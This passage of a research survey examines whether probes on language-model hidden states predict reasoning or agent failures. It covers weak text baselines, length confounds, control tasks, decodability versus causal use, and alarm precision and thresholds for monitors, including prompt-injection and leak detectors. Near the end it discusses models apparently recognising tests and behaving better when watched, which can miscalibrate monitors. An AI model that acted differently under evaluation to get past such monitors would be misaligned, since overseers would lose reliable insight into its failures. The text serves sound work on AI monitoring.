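In other tests, hidden states improved predictions less once the baseline accounted for the question itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* added hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a reply to the model's token probabilities, which raised the AUROC by 0.153 on a set of logic questions. When the baseline also included facts about each question, such as how many steps its proof needed, the gain was 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. *Geometry of Confabulation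 and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline that used only the prompt, a difference within the noise.

Comparing two answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but another confound can remain. In the looped model, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 such pairs. In a larger set of pairs, it did so 76% of the time when the wrong answer appeared earlier in its reply than the right answer did in its own, and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may have detected that the model was about to answer too soon. A classifier based on word frequencies did about as well within pairs, so this sign was also visible in the text.

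Length can also explain apparent success at finding the step where a trace fails. Most single-step failures happened late, so Subhnil and colleagues tried a rule that always names a step at the same relative depth. At a depth of 0.75, the rule would name step 15 in a trace with steps numbered 0 to 20. On 2,289 of the 4B model's single-step failures, the rule came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. Probes trained to find that step averaged 46.3% over ten training runs, and none of them beat the rule. For the 8B model, the rule scored 50%, while the one kind of probe they tested scored 43%, or 40% with extra inputs.

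The hidden states may still contain the information despite these results. The average of five 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one version of the experiment, although the gain in another version could have been chance. The step labels also came from few continuations, and two rounds of labelling assigned different kinds of failure to 84 of 815 traces. A flaw in extracting the hidden states meant that about half the readings for the final step came from an earlier step.

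The same problem affects AI agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. On three sets of failed runs, always choosing the last step as the point of failure was right 67 to 96% of the time, more often than any method that used the content of the run. In most of these failures, the agent had given up, and the step where it gave up was by convention labelled as the point of failure. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 11% had a step after which success was impossible.

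### How good is the text baseline?

The visible text may contain the same warning as the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues measured eleven features of each trace, such as how often the model checked or abandoned its work and where the answer appeared. A classifier that combined these features had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, compared with 0.81 for the hidden-state probe. The probe's lead was 0.035 and 0.036, below the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require as evidence of extra information in the hidden states.

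The probe would have passed if the baseline had used a weaker classifier. Logistic regression, which can only add up the weighted features, reached AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.738 on the same eleven features, so the probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071. But the probe did capture some information that the features missed, because adding its score to them raised the AUROC by about 0.04.

Yuan and colleagues' first-step probe scored 0.20 higher than a simple word-frequency classifier, which they took as confirmation that models conceal their errors. Part of that lead may be due to the weakness of the baseline.

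For the looped model, the fine-tuned language model that matched the probe (0.770 against 0.758) did far better than word frequencies (0.641). But its score fell to 0.523 when the researcher labelled replies by their first final answer instead of their last, while the probe stayed at 0.777. On a second set of questions, the two were close again (0.701 for the language model and 0.683 for the probe). *ROM* (2026) also uses a simple text baseline, but on a different task, classifying the points where Qwen3-8B finishes one solution and goes on to another. It reports about 85% accuracy for probes and 63% for the baseline, which uses single words and word pairs.

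The better baseline may not explain why Yuan and colleagues found a lead of 0.20 and Subhnil and colleagues found one of about 0.04. Yuan and colleagues tested the first step of short solutions, while Subhnil and colleagues tested the whole of long traces. A finished trace contains far more visible clues, such as abandoned attempts, so a text classifier should do better there whatever its quality.

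Hidden states can also detect failures clearly better than the text does. Naagarajan and Streif scored each agent run by how far its hidden states strayed from those of successful runs. This score detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length, 0.716 for number of steps and 0.551 for a measure of the text's meaning. After they removed the effect of length, the hidden states still scored 0.679 and the text measure 0.543. However, the text measure's performance depended heavily on the test setup. Its AUROC dropped from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed which language model played the customer, while the hidden states' AUROC rose slightly.

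### Problems, layers and labels

Subhnil and colleagues had at least four traces for each problem. In a random split, 97.6% of the test traces would share a problem with a training trace, so the probe could score well by recognising problems. They compared a random split with one that kept each problem's traces together. The random split barely raised the AUROC, from 0.814 to 0.817 for the 4B model, but it widened the gap in miss rates between single-step failures and near misses from 3.7 to 8.5 points, enough to exceed their 8-point minimum. Sharing problems between training and test data can therefore change a conclusion even when the AUROC hardly moves. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that related examples in the training and test data had inflated its own earlier results.

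Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can also inflate a score. If 30 layers gave unrelated, useless scores on 100 answers, half of them wrong, the best layer would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average by luck. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the inflation is usually smaller. Yuan and colleagues chose the best layer on the same 100 problems they used for their cross-validated scores. This may be one reason their smallest model's score fell so far on new problems, though three of their other models scored higher on them than in cross-validation. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 without using the failure types, and neighbouring layers did almost as well.

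Some labels don't measure what their names suggest. In one test of the looped model on school mathematics, 61% of answers counted as correct when replies were limited to 224 tokens. When the limit was doubled, 94% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. Many of the "errors" had been unfinished solutions, and a probe could predict these by recognising which ones were slow. On an earlier set of logic questions, 56% of the replies stated the correct conclusion before the point where the probe read them, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting one.

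Labelling errors that depend on the length of a response can make any signal that also depends on length look better than it is. Random errors are less harmful. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that errors unrelated to a signal pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, leave the ranking of methods unchanged.

### Control tasks for probes

Even with clean labels, a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 17. Because the tags are random, a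 probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with each word.

They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network did almost the same on real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

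Low selectivity doesn't always mean a bad probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states contain information about which word they represent. A probe can therefore do well on the control task partly by reading the hidden states, as it is supposed to.

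More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning would give the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for an error probe could shuffle the labels among attempts at the same problem.

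A badly chosen dataset can make it impossible to control for format. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to tell three kinds of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the effects of the source also removed any differences between the kinds of reasoning. This design therefore can't separate reasoning from format, and the drop to chance doesn't show that the hidden states contain nothing about the kind of reasoning.

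### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can pass every control and still read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from models that process sequences of nested brackets, where the correct way to find the next closing bracket is known. Probes could read which open bracket had to close next, how deeply the brackets were nested, and a measure of distance between them. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

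A layer can also affect the answer even when probes can read little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the hidden states that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A monitor placed by probe accuracy alone would have missed the layers where patching still changed the answer.

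Claims that a model "knows" better than it answers can overstate the evidence for internal conflict. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the last layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. The information was present, but the probe result doesn't establish whether it competed with the wrong answer or had no influence. "Internal conflict" would describe how the model works only if the two competed.

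Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing what changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) explains that the removal must be complete but leave unrelated information intact, and that earlier tests of this kind found no reliable link between how well a probe reads a property and how much the model depends on it. Researchers also need to compare the results with those of random changes. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along a direction linked to one kind of reasoning, a measure of accuracy reached 40.0%, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

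Yuan and colleagues' four failed repairs and the taxi model's misleading compression scores both illustrate the difference between predicting a failure and explaining it. A monitor can be useful without explaining failures, but people must be able to act on its alarms.

### When failures are rare

In tests, a fifth or more of the answers are often wrong. In everyday use, serious failures may be much rarer, and most alarms can then be false even if the detector is good. Suppose that a warning catches 80% of failures and also goes off in 10% of good runs. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, the share of alarms that are real is

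$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

At a failure rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to check about 13 alarms to find one real failure.

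Naagarajan and Streif set their detector to raise false alarms on 10% of good runs, and their figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures. They calculated that one in four of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and about one in 17 if 1% did. They recommend using such a detector to choose which runs people review first, not to replace the review.

Reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching a few extra failures. At a failure rate of 1%, catching every failure would raise precision only from 7.5% to 9.2%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of good runs would raise it to 45%. A second check can remove many of the false alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends running a probe on every conversation and a language model, which takes more compute, only on the ones the probe flags. If the second check kept 90% of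 the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the 80 real and 990 false alarms would fall to 72 and about 50, and precision would be 59%. This assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

False alarms also add up when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, ten independent checks would flag 40% of good runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when an agent was about to leak information. Of the agent's calls the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes, fewer than the 69% expected if flags were independent.

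### Choosing a threshold

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no unsafe runs at the threshold people need. For example, suppose that out of 100 safe runs, six score higher than all 10 unsafe runs and the other 94 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most five safe runs will miss every unsafe run.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict that an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. In two other settings, monitors that combined hidden states with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 and caught 64% and 72% of the target cases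 at the same target false-alarm rate.

Setting a strict threshold takes more data than researchers often have. To be 95% confident that a threshold will flag at most 5% of safe cases, they need at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent cases. The calculation assumes that the cases used to set the threshold resemble those the monitor will later be used on. In Gao's tests, thresholds intended to flag 10% of safe cases flagged 19 to 20% of the safe cases in new data.

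A small change in the scores can cause such an error. If the scores of safe runs follow a bell curve, a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average flags 10% of them. If the average rises by 0.44 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 20%. A fall of the same size would cut false alarms to about 4%, but if the scores of unsafe runs fell too, the monitor would miss more failures.

A shift of this kind can occur when a model recognises a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' readings suggest that models sometimes do this without mentioning it in their output. If a model's hidden states represent a situation as a test, a threshold set on test runs may not suit ordinary use. A probe trained on failures from tests and good runs from ordinary conversations might learn to detect tests rather than failures. If the model also behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers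 will see fewer failures, and the rest may come from unusually convincing tests or be failures the model can't avoid.

Developers can set the false-alarm rate using ordinary conversations, where most runs are good. Measuring how many failures a monitor catches is harder, because it requires examples of failure. Rare failures in ordinary use are hard to find without a monitor, and those that developers do find are likely to be obvious.
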